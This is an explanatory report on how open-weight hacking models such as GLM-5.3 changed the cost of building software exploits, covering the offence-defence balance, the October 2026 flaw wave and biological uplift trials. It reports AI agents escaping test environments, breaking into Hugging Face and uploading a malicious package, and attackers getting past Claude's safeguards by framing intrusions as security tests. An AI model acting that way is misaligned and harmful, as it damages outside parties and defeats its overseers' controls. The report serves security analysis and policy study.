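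Microsoft doesn't publish the source code of Windows, so the researchers gave the model compiled programs from before and after 21 fixes. It built eight complete exploits, at an average cost of about $2,000. Keeping source code secret therefore offers less protection than it used to.

Mythos Preview was a restricted model, and the Firefox test used one component outside the browser. In October 2026, Ament and colleagues at Epoch AI tried a harder task with the open-weight model GLM-5.3. They gave it a current version of Firefox, simple tools and all the information public on the day that version was released. The model had to create a web page that would send a file from a visitor's computer to the attacker without the visitor clicking on anything. A criminal could use such a page to steal saved passwords, or the cookies that keep people logged in to websites.

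Mozilla, which develops Firefox, tries to keep attackers from using its fixes to find and exploit flaws. It describes security fixes in the public code as ordinary improvements, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), a German account of the experiment. It also restricts access to the original bug reports until most users have updated (Braun and Kerschbaumer, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, 2026). GLM-5.3 identified the security fixes anyway. After one instruction, it chose which flaws to exploit and planned the attack without further help.

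The model produced a working attack on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing power. The researchers allowed up to 48 hours per attempt, and the fastest successful attempt took 12 hours. None of the companies hosting the model, including Z.ai, blocked the work. The researchers had described it as a security exercise, which a criminal could also claim.

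The $1,000 figure excludes preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, which included running preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. An attacker starting from scratch would face some of these costs, but could then reuse the same setup for every new release.

For the most recent versions, a published fix wasn't enough. Firefox's other protections kept the model away from the file until it found another flaw that nobody had reported. KIberblick adds that GLM-5.3 found this flaw again in every attempt. The researchers told Mozilla, which closed the hole in Firefox 159 on 27 October. They expect this to make similar attacks substantially harder, but it is not known whether one would work against Firefox 159.

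A similar attempt on Google's browser, Chrome, failed after about $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues warn that better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed, so the failure is weak evidence that Chrome is safe. But the Firefox work had about the same budget, which suggests that Chrome was harder for this model with this setup. The price of $1,000 per attack on Firefox therefore doesn't carry over to all software.

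The experiment shows that disguising a fix no longer delays attackers much. If a fix is public for a week before a user installs it, and an exploit takes two days to build, the attacker has five days to use it. If the gap is 19 days, the attacker has 17. Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, to release them faster, and to avoid publishing several fixes at once if an attacker could combine the flaws. Firefox and Chrome have moved to weekly updates, which shorten the period of danger but don't eliminate it.

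### From a working exploit to a successful attack

An exploit gets an attacker past one defence, and modern software has several. Browsers, for example, run each website's code in a sandbox, a walled-off part of the program with few powers. Mythos Preview found flaws that would let an attacker out of Firefox's sandbox, but Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) points out that these are useful only to someone who has already taken over the sandbox through another flaw. So a program has many more flaws than ways to break into it.

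Xiao and colleagues note that attackers with a complete exploit must also find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. In the Firefox case, a criminal would have to get people to visit the prepared page. After stealing the visitors' login cookies, the criminal would have to use them before the cookies expired or a bank noticed something odd, and then move the money somewhere safe.

The saying that attackers need only one success is therefore half true. One flaw may be enough to get into a company's network, but an intruder who then spends days moving through it has to avoid setting off any alarm. AI is making these later steps easier too. The models that completed AISI's simulated attacks carried out most of these steps, although nobody was defending those networks.

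Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether attackers or defenders benefit more overall from open-weight hacking models. Their experiment can't settle that because it measures only the attacker's costs, and defenders can use the same models to fix flaws before anyone exploits them.

### The offence-defence balance

Scholars of war use the term "offence-defence balance" for the relative ease of attacking and defending. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann define it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's deployed forces. If it takes $3 million to overcome a defence that cost $1 million, the balance is 3:1. Other writers use the term for the damage an attack does or for the difficulty of carrying one out. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues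 that finding ways to push the balance towards defence is more useful than deciding which side it favours.

A single ratio also leaves out the effect of scale. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask what happens when both sides invest more. In their example, a wall along half of a country's border does little good because the attacker can go round it, so a wall along the whole border is much more than twice as useful. Doubling both sides' resources can therefore help the defender, even though the ratio stays the same.

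They apply this reasoning to zero-days, which are flaws that an attacker knows about and the software's developers don't. Suppose a program contains N flaws. Over some period the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random, and the defender fixes everything it finds. The expected number of zero-days that the attacker ends up with is:

S = A × (N − D) / N

An attacker's zero-days are the flaws that it has found and the defender has missed. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and both sides search equally hard. If each finds 10, the attacker has nine zero-days, because the defender has probably found only one of the attacker's ten. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25. If each finds 90, the attacker has nine again, and if both find all 100, it has none.

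Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. They argue that it appears when a defender can secure each weak point and eventually has the resources to cover all of them. Missile defence probably doesn't qualify, since interceptors would interfere with one another long before they blocked every path to the target. Software might qualify, because a program has a finite number of flaws and a repaired flaw stays repaired.

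### How well AI fits the theory

The formula assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. That was fairly reasonable for human researchers, who seem to rarely find the same flaw, although Garfinkel and Dafoe call the evidence inconclusive. AI probably breaks this assumption in the defenders' favour. If both sides search with the same model, they will tend to find the same flaws, and a flaw that the defender has already fixed is no use to the attacker. GLM-5.3, for example, repeatedly found the same hole in Firefox. But defenders benefit from this overlap only if they search as thoroughly as the attackers do. Mozilla had been searching its own code with frontier models, and that hole was still there.

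AI also brings defenders closer to finding every flaw, though it is hard to tell how close. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that attackers lose their long-term advantage when flaws are cheap to find. Mozilla had seen no kind of flaw that people can find but Mythos Preview can't, and no flaw from the model that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. If that holds, better models won't keep revealing new kinds of weakness. Yet GPT-6 Cyber found 81 more flaws in November, months after Mozilla had fixed the 271 that Mythos Preview found. Either the newer model found flaws that the older one had missed, or programmers had added new ones in the meantime.

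Another problem for the theory is that its formula assumes programmers introduce no new flaws. AI helps programmers write code faster, and new code contains new mistakes. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defenders to win in the long run only if they find flaws faster than programmers introduce them.

Cheap AI also doesn't help companies that never use it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) looks at organisations that lag behind in security and points out that an attacker who invests something will beat a defender who invests nothing.

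*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) nearly reverses Garfinkel and Dafoe's prediction. In its model, attackers use AI partly to undo the benefits of the defender's AI. The more a defender has invested, the more there is to undo, so a defender's early advantage can shrink as it spends more. This seems plausible for software that detects intruders, because attackers can practise against it until they evade it, but less plausible for repairs, because attackers can't exploit a flaw that has been fixed, however good their AI is.

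The assumption that causes the most trouble is that a flaw stops being useful to attackers as soon as the defender finds it. In practice, it stops being useful when the user installs the fix. Until then, publishing the fix can tell attackers about a flaw that they would otherwise have missed. An extra term in the formula accounts for this:

S = A × (N − D) / N + u × D

Here u is the share of the defender's fixes that a machine hasn't installed. The table shows how many of 100 flaws an attacker could use against that machine at the end of a year, if the defender publishes fixes at a steady rate and attackers can exploit every flaw they learn about.

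| Flaws found by each side | Fixes installed at once | Fixes installed a week late | Fixes installed a year late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9 | 19 |
| 50 | 25 | 26 | 75 |
| 90 | 9 | 11 | 99 |
| 100 | 0 | 2 | 100 |

The danger to a machine that updates a week late rises and then falls, almost as it does for one that updates at once. For a machine that is a year behind, the danger never falls, and the defenders' search for flaws increases it. If only the attacker searched and found 50 flaws, the attacker could use those 50 against the machine. If the defenders also find 50 and publish the fixes, the attacker can use 75.

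These figures exaggerate the danger because they assume attackers can already turn every fix into an exploit. Mythos Preview produced exploits for eight of 18 Firefox fixes, and GLM-5.3 produced none for Chrome. But the assumption becomes more realistic as models improve.

### Which systems become safer

Widely available hacking models are likely to favour defenders when software updates itself within days, and attackers when equipment goes months or years without an update.

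Online services have the best prospects. A company that runs a service on its own servers can install a fix before telling anyone about it, which avoids a patch gap. Firefox is also close to the best case, according to Xiao and colleagues, because it downloads fixes automatically and the user only has to restart it. Attackers will still have a few days to exploit some flaws before the fixes take effect, and people who leave their browser open for weeks will be exposed for longer. But old flaws soon lose their value to attackers, so each one that Mozilla finds and fixes is a lasting gain for most of its users.

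Office computers are in between. Xiao and colleagues use Microsoft's Autopatch service as an example of fairly fast updating. It typically takes seven days to offer a fix to 90% of an organisation's devices, and it doesn't force them to restart until day 11. Mythos Preview would have finished all eight of its Windows exploits before any of those devices received the fix. A company on this schedule benefits from AI-assisted repairs, but it is in danger for a week or two after each important one. KIberblick reports that Ament and colleagues are especially worried about routers and phones, because these often get fixes only after weeks or months.

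A hospital scanner or the controller of a pump in a water plant can be much further behind on updates. Often only the manufacturer can supply an update, and the owner can install it only during planned maintenance, if at all. The device may still contain the same software as newer equipment. Many routers and industrial devices, for example, use the Linux kernel, the core of a free operating system. According to EconoTimes, GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 flaws in that kernel and built 948 working exploits. These exploits give more power to someone who already has access to a machine, so an attacker would first need another way in. But any flaw that developers fix in the current version may remain in a device that nobody updates.

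Such devices are often safe mainly because attackers can't reach them. A hospital can keep its scanners off the internet, put them on a separate network and watch for unusual traffic. Sabotaging an industrial process may also require detailed knowledge of the plant, although a criminal who wants a ransom may only need to stop the machine.

These owners may benefit more from spending money on responding to break-ins than on finding flaws. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) simulates a defender who chooses how much to invest in each before an attacker decides what to do. When attacks were very cheap, the defender did best by putting all the extra money into response. A defender who could improve both spent 24% less to make attackers give up than one who could only improve at finding flaws. A hospital, for example, can learn to notice an intruder and disconnect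 a scanner quickly, even though it can't rewrite the scanner's software.

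## What happened after advanced hacking models became free to download in 2026?

Since 28 August 2026, when Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, anyone has been able to download a model that can build sophisticated exploits. In April, several people had predicted what would happen if attackers got such a model, and the months since August are a first test of those predictions. By early December, there had been a surge in newly discovered software flaws and some serious break-ins, but no known event that fits the working definition of a security crisis. How reassuring that is depends on why the harm has been limited.

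### The forecasts of April 2026

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, it warned that similar abilities would soon spread, perhaps to people with no commitment to using them safely, and that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". Two days later Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, predicted that the model would reveal to attackers unknown flaws in almost all of the world's software. "It would be chaos," he wrote. On 10 April Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of the model.

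All three quotations come from *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). Nathan Lambert is an AI researcher who argues for open-weight models. He chose Anthropic and Wiblin as examples of exaggeration and thought Mowshowitz more reasonable, so the three are not a fair sample of opinion at the time. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) gave a more cautious forecast. It expected attackers to exploit more known but unrepaired flaws over the following months, with a higher risk of large outages and data breaches.

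Most of these statements are hard to prove wrong. A prediction that consequences "could" be severe isn't disproved if they turn out mild, and Chmura did not say how large the increase would be. Wiblin's forecast is the easiest to test because it includes both a condition and a result.

### From restricted access to free downloads

At first, access to Anthropic's strongest models tightened. On 12 June Amazon told senior White House officials about a jailbreak in Anthropic's Fable model. The White House then imposed export controls on Fable and Mythos, another Anthropic model, that covered all foreign nationals. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, Anthropic found the rule so complicated to follow that it withdrew both entirely.

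Later that month, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was making attacks faster, larger and more sophisticated. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took the warning to mean that the agencies no longer thought anyone could keep attackers from getting these abilities.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. The developer's own description, *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026), states that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, which came out in June, and that all the improvement came from post-training, the further training after a model's initial learning from text. Hacking ability grew faster than Z.ai had expected. The score on ExploitBench, which tests building exploits for known flaws, rose from 24.4 to 54.4 (Cornelißen, 2026). Z.ai thus more than doubled the score in about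 two months without a new base model. Other developers with a good base model may be able to do the same.

Z.ai presented the release as a challenge to the restrictions on Mythos. According to Baptista and Chen, the company argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced tools too. It also launched OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to search code for flaws.

GLM-5.3 came close to meeting Wiblin's condition. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts in Anthropic's tests, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. A difference that small could easily be chance. Less than five months after the April forecasts, criminals and hostile states could download a model that was about as good as Mythos Preview at building exploits. In November, Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched the newer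 Claude Mythos 5 in the British government's tests.

### "Black October"

In October developers disclosed a series of critical flaws in software that much of the internet relies on. GitLab, a platform where programmers store and edit code, had a flaw with the maximum severity score of 10. It let an attacker without an account run any program on the server (Arghire, *Max-Severity GitLab Vulnerability Exploited Against Alpine Linux*, 2026). The fixes that GitLab released on 12 October did not cover a second flaw of the same severity, so administrators soon had to update again (eSecurity Planet, *GitLab Patches Second 10.0 RCE Flaw in October, Forcing Another Security Update*, 2026).

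The most widely discussed problem was PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind a large share of websites. Both had a severity score of 9.2 and let attackers run their own programs on a server. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026) explains that news of the flaws leaked before the developers had a fix ready, and they had to schedule emergency updates. Until those updates arrived, attackers could learn about flaws that server owners had no way to patch.

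The software developer Drew Silcock listed eight problems from about a week, including a set of Linux flaws that somebody accidentally posted in the wrong group chat (Silcock (2026), in *Is this the new cyber normal?*). By the end of the month, people were calling it "Black October". The security expert Bruce Schneier quoted a comment that 3% of all the critical flaws ever recorded had come to light in a single month, and agreed that "It is a new world out there" (Schneier (2026), in *AI Vulnerability Finding*).

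However, a disclosure doesn't necessarily involve an attack, so a month of alarming announcements can mean attackers are gaining ground, defenders are finally clearing a backlog, or both.

The wave is also weak evidence about open-weight models in particular. In *100.000 CVEs*, Cornelißen (2026) reports that Josh Bressers of the security company VulnCheck attributes most of the growth in recorded flaws to AI. AI may have found PHP2Shell and the GitLab flaws, but this general trend doesn't establish that it did. Even where AI did find a flaw, the researcher may have used a closed model.

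### The victims, and whether AI was involved

Attackers had begun to exploit PHP2Shell by 23 October. Palo Alto Networks, a firewall maker, reported attacks on the web pages customers use to manage its equipment, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers Exploit PHP2Shell Flaws in Internet-Exposed Palo Alto Networks Management Interfaces* (2026). Only customers who had left those pages open to the internet were exposed.

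The GitLab flaw affected Alpine Linux, a version of Linux that many online services run on. Arghire writes that hackers exploited the flaw against the project's server, while The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux's GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026) describes an attempt. The project rebuilt the server and found that updating GitLab had not been enough, because the flaw was also in a separate copy of the programming language Ruby. An intruder who could alter Alpine's code might have gained access to the computers of everyone who later installed it.

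Criminals did more damage in shipping. A new ransomware group called n0n broke into a company that provides computer services to the maritime industry, and through it got into more than 40 port authorities and shipping companies. *Supply chain attack lets ransomware group inside 40+ shipping companies* (Cimpanu, 2026) reports that n0n listed its victims on 12 October and gave them a week to pay. The group must have broken in before that date, so the PHP flaws are an unlikely explanation. Breaking into a supplier to reach its customers is also an old method that doesn't require AI.

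On 29 October TechCrunch reported that Binance, a large cryptocurrency exchange, had paused withdrawals over a suspected theft of billions of dollars. Lambert cites this as a possible sign of growing danger, but adds that cryptocurrency companies are a poor indicator because they have a long history of such thefts. Any role for AI in this theft is only presumed. The sum is far below the $100 billion threshold for a crisis, and a theft mostly moves wealth to the thief, whereas an attack like NotPetya destroys it.

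The next case, in November, involved OpenEMR, a free health records system that an estimated 100,000 medical providers use for more than 200 million patients. VulnCheck set up decoy OpenEMR servers in seven countries. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that attackers were exploiting five newly published flaws within 24 hours. Over the next 23 days, the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks from only 12 internet addresses. The intruders stole database passwords and installed hidden ways to get back in. The decoys held no patient records, but real clinics run the same software. Again, the speed alone doesn't show that AI was involved, because attackers have long used simple programs to try new flaws on thousands of servers.

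The best-documented use of AI in an attack is older than any of these cases, and it involved a closed model. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming tool, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The group got the model to help by presenting the attacks as legitimate security tests, and it broke into a small number of the organisations. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in only for a few decisions. The model also made up information, such as passwords that didn't work.

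Anthropic could describe this campaign because the attackers used its service, and it had records of their requests. If they had run GLM-5.3 on their own machines, neither Z.ai nor anyone else would have had such records. Blanco reports that by 6 October nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Even if criminals were using it every day, public attribution would probably take some time, because investigators usually see the damage to a network and not the model used to plan the attack.

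### What 100,000 flaws mean

By 13 November, VulnCheck had counted 100,222 software flaws published in 2026. The website CVE.ICU had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 in the whole of 2025. Specialists had expected far fewer. Trend Micro's *making sense of the vulnpocalypse* (2026) cites a mid-year forecast of about 66,000 for 2026.

Some of the growth in recorded flaws comes from changes in record-keeping. Two large cataloguers, GitHub and VulnCheck, expanded their work and added old records, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*. More organisations can also now issue the official identifiers. Anthropic's own programme accounts for about 0.5% of the total; VulnCheck had credited the company with 442 flaws by 9 November.

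VulnCheck also reports that the share of flaws exploited has stayed at about 1.4%. Because the total number of flaws has doubled, attackers now exploit twice as many.

| Period | Recorded flaws | Share exploited | Exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, if the share was already 1.4% | 48,150 | 1.4% | about 670 |
| 2025, from VulnCheck's annual report | more than 40,000 | 1% | 422 |
| 2026, up to 13 November | 100,222 | 1.4% | about 1,400 |

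The middle row, from CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized*, doesn't fit the description of a stable 1.4%. The two shares are probably based on different definitions, for example of which flaws to include or how long to wait for signs of exploitation. From a baseline of 422, the number of exploited flaws would have more than tripled. The safest reading is that it has at least doubled, provided VulnCheck's 1.4% holds for all of 2026.

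If anything, the way flaws are recorded makes a stable exploited share more worrying, because old entries that attackers ignore can lower it. Suppose that 20,000 of the records in 2026 were such entries. The 1,400 exploited flaws would then be 1.75% of the remaining 80,000, rather than 1.4% of all 100,000. On the other hand, the number of flaws known to be exploited also grows when people look harder for exploitation. VulnCheck found eight exploited flaws in OpenEMR because it had set up OpenEMR decoys, and none of the eight was on the American government's list of exploited flaws.

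Other measurements suggest less change, though they come from before October. At mid-year, Help Net Security reported that the number of flaws needing urgent repair, because attackers were using them or soon would, had stayed flat. Trend Micro reported that the share of flaws rated critical had also roughly halved as the total grew. The website Zero Day Clock counted 57,883 new flaws in the first eight months of 2026 and 674 additions to lists of exploited flaws. It warns against dividing one count by the other, largely because letting more organizations issue identifiers raised the first count but not the second.

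If there were about 58,000 new flaws by the end of August and about 98,000 by mid-November, roughly 40,000 appeared in eleven weeks, and the rate rose from about 240 a day to about 540. Around two-fifths of the year's flaws had therefore been public for less than three months when VulnCheck gave its figure of 1.4%, and attackers may still exploit some of them.

Attackers are getting faster. They took an average of 72 hours to exploit a flaw in 2025 and 24 hours in 2026, according to an analyst at the security firm Recorded Future quoted in Carrier Management (2026). For a hospital that installs updates monthly, this speed matters more than the total number of flaws. The total also gives a flaw in a hobbyist's program the same weight as one in Windows, although WannaCry needed only one Windows flaw.

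### Would an open-weight Mythos have been "fine"?

In April, Lambert was unsure what would happen if a model like Mythos became free to download. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he called the case more nuanced than earlier warnings about open-weight models, which had concerned more hypothetical dangers. By 6 October he was more confident. He wrote that GLM-5.3 was as capable as Mythos, which people had talked about as a cyber weapon, yet more than a month after GLM-5.3's release there was little public evidence that much had changed. He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos with open weights. He expected such a release to bring more security incidents, but as a continuation of the existing trend rather than a sudden jump in risk.

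After the October disclosures, Lambert wrote on 30 October that he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it. He thought "fine" might be the wrong word for a change that would force the whole industry to work differently with software, at great expense. He also gave more credit to those in the AI safety community who had predicted a period of instability. But he still saw a large difference between technology companies having to work harder and public infrastructure breaking down, and only the first had happened. He cited Epoch AI's Firefox attack as an example of how an exploit is only one of several steps towards doing harm.

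Some critics replied that leading figures in AI had never predicted a "true disaster." Lambert answered with the quotations from April. Wiblin's supports him, since "an actual disaster" is hard to read any other way. Anthropic's supports him only weakly, because it warned only about what could happen.

A more serious problem is that Lambert uses evidence from an August release to support a claim about an April one. In between, defenders had almost five months with Mythos Preview and found more than 10,000 flaws. If criminals had got the model on the day it was announced, those flaws would still have been there for them to find. September may have been quiet after GLM-5.3's release because the head start worked, which would be a reason to hold back such models at first.

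His evidence does count against the strongest warnings. Everyone has had access to a model of about this ability since August, and essential services have not collapsed. Wiblin's forecast looks wrong so far, at least for a release that followed months of preparation. Mowshowitz's word "chaos" describes October fairly well for the people who had to repair and update software, but much less well for everyone else. Anthropic was right about how soon the abilities would spread.

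### Why has the harm been limited so far?

Attackers may not need better tools yet. In the first week of September, days after GLM-5.3's release, Zero Day Clock's data from decoy computers showed attackers trying to exploit flaws published in 2017, 2018 and 2019. Enough computers apparently still have these flaws to make this worthwhile. In mid-September, Sanabria (2026) wrote in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* that criminals were using AI to improve deceptive emails, clone websites and carry out parts of some attacks. He had seen little sign that they routinely used it to find unknown flaws, and no increase in the use of such flaws. He thinks this is because criminals avoid extra work and still make enough money from years-old flaws.

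This explanation has the most direct evidence, but it is only partly comforting. If companies replace their oldest equipment, criminals will have more reason to look for new flaws, and by then the models will be better at finding them.

Criminals, like hospitals, may be slow to adopt AI. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that monitoring of closed models had discouraged attackers, who risked revealing their plans to the developer. With an open-weight model, they can work in private on eight powerful chips in a warehouse, but they first have to rent or buy the chips and learn to use the model.

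Much of the AI-written attack material in public is also poor. VulnCheck reviews programs that people post online to demonstrate how to exploit a flaw. Peterson (2026), in *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, reports that AI-made fakes are now common when an important flaw appears. These posts often contain a polished description but no attack code. Competent criminals don't publish their tools, so this is better evidence about amateurs than about organised gangs. Sanabria expects criminals to adopt AI quickly once it can carry out a whole attack by itself.

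The defenders' head start probably helped too, but nobody can say how much. In July, a VulnCheck researcher judged that AI was so far helping people find flaws more than exploit them, and that attackers had exploited only 1% of the flaws AI had found (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). One would expect this if mostly defenders had the best models, but the assessment came a month before GLM-5.3's release, so it can't show what happens once attackers have a similar model.

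Finally, too little time may have passed for attacks to come to light. By early December, GLM-5.3's weights had been public for 14 weeks and Kimi K3.1 Pro's for about a month. Intruders can stay in a network for months before anyone notices, and victims often keep quiet. Anthropic detected the Chinese espionage campaign in September 2025 and described it publicly two months later, which is fast for such an investigation. Reliable totals for a year's break-ins usually appear well into the following year. Until then, the well-known incidents are enough to rule out a visible catastrophe but not a steady rise in smaller crimes.

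These explanations lead to different expectations for 2027. If criminals are satisfied with old flaws, their use of unknown flaws should stay low as long as plenty of unrepaired machines remain. If they are merely slow, that use should start to rise even though the old flaws still work.

### An attack that needed no proliferation

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its own autonomous agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models for download. It was one of the year's most striking incidents, but it did not result from the spread of models to new holders. OpenAI had switched off the models' usual safeguards for security tests because it intended the models to stay inside an isolated environment. According to a Bloomberg report cited by Carrier Management, the attack took hours, while a human would probably have needed weeks.

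*The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that by mid-August Anthropic and independent researchers had described other agents that escaped from tests and hacked outsiders. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents involving Claude models. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

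Supporters of open-weight models cited the attack on Hugging Face in their favour, and the commentary *when guardrails go wrong* calls it a clear example of why such models make defence easier. The attack came from a closed developer, and nobody had leaked, copied or published any weights.

Here a single developer caused damage without meaning any harm, whereas the argument from speed assumes that a dangerous capability does its damage after it has reached many people. Hugging Face had no adaptation buffer, since outsiders could hardly prepare for a model that was still in testing. None of these incidents was a crisis, but a more capable model that escaped in the same way could cause one before any competitor had matched it. The main protection against such accidents is for developers to isolate their tests better, and restricting who can download a model doesn't help with that.

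## Is biological misuse a different case?

Free hacking models have so far led to many incidents but no crisis, but this is a poor guide to what would happen if free models helped people cause disease. That capability would spread by the same routes as hacking ability, including published weights, but biological defences take much longer to build than software fixes, and a single successful attack could kill millions. On the other hand, an attacker who downloads a model still needs a laboratory and the skill to use it.

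### Why the hacking record may not carry over

Mozilla can send a fix to most Firefox users within days, but nobody can protect people from a new pathogen that quickly. Western regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines in December 2020, eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. That was a record, yet most people in the poorest countries waited more than a year longer for a dose. In biology, the time institutions need to adapt (R) is years, even if the capability spreads within months.

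The damage from hacking also tends to be limited, because a company can disconnect its machines and restore its files from backups. A contagious disease keeps spreading after the attacker has stopped. The World Health Organization estimated that COVID-19 led to about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, compared with the hundreds required by the working definition of a security crisis.

Defenders against hackers also get constant practice because attacks happen every day. Deliberate biological attacks are so rare that there is no trend to watch, and the first clear sign of a new danger could be a disaster. Preparations for an attack are also hard to spot. Michael O'Hanlon, replying to Chan in *AI risks from non-state actors*, points out that biological laboratories lack the size and distinctive features that make other weapons sites easier to monitor. Governments have never agreed on a way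 to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons.

### What a model does not supply

An AI model can do nearly all the work of hacking, because the target is also software. In biology, someone with good advice from a model still has to obtain the materials and equipment, learn to handle them, and repeat experiments that take days or weeks and often fail for no obvious reason. Every purchase gives a supplier a chance to ask questions. Biologists call the know-how that comes from practice "tacit knowledge", and it is hard to convey in a written answer.

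Aum Shinrikyo, a rich Japanese cult with trained scientists among its members, tried to use biological weapons in the early 1990s and killed nobody with them. Few people have a motive to try, either, because a pandemic, unlike ransomware, would earn its maker no money and might kill the maker's own family.

Biosecurity specialists disagree about how reassuring this is. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak safeguard. They and their co-authors have about 60 years of combined laboratory experience.

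Many people also have those skills already. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 came from a scientist at an army laboratory. The essay *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that help for experts matters more than help for novices and will come first. According to *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), in September 2026 Anthropic described five concerning cases in which scientists used its Claude models. Anthropic could block these scientists only because they were using its service.

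Automation may weaken the hands-on barrier too. In *LabApprentice* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and ran the programs for laboratory robots and instruments. The researchers still designed the experiments, did the bench work and judged the results, so the system can't yet replace a trained person, but it is an early sign of what robots could take over.

### How researchers measure uplift

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes uplift as a change in what people can do that results from access to AI. To measure it, researchers divide people at random into two groups, give only one of them AI, and compare the results. A common measure is the risk ratio:

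RR = success rate with AI / success rate without AI

If 10% of people in a trial succeed with AI and 5% succeed without it, the ratio of success rates is 2. The group without AI normally has internet access, because a would-be attacker has it too. Otherwise, researchers would credit the model with everything people could have found using a search engine.

Most safety testing is simpler than this. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that automatically graded questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's published biology testing, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Such tests are cheap and easy to compare, but they measure only what a model knows, not whether a person can use that knowledge.

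### The trials

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial with real laboratory work, held in the summer of 2025. Its 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Over eight weeks, they had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked without a teacher, using harmless materials, on tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus. One group had the internet, and the other also had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

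Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

The models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, since 73 of the 77 people who had them failed. But the trial can't exclude a 2.62-fold increase in the success rate, from 6.6% to about 17%. The researchers had planned for far more successes, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. With so few, they calculate that they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

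Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. Of the participants with AI, 68.8% succeeded at keeping cells alive, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (range 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which fits the idea that people learn laboratory work better by watching it.

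Participants in the trial did not have to buy materials, set up a laboratory, hide what they were doing or join the separate tasks into one project, as a real attacker would. But an attacker might have more time, more motivation or a skilled partner. And five people with almost no experience completed the core tasks using only the internet and about 150 hours in a well-stocked laboratory, which supports Jia and colleagues' warning about relying on inexperience.

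A later analysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), challenges the view that poor manual skill explains the result. It draws on the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. One task began with choosing the right materials, which required only a computer. Sixty people requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as choosing correctly. But according to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 ended up using a wrong combination and another four used a wrong method. Of the other 29, who could still have succeeded, 12 did (41%).

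The models had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. The 41% probably overstates the others' chances, since people who chose well may also have been better at lab work. Even so, the models' poor quality was part of the barrier in 2025, and newer models are reducing that part.

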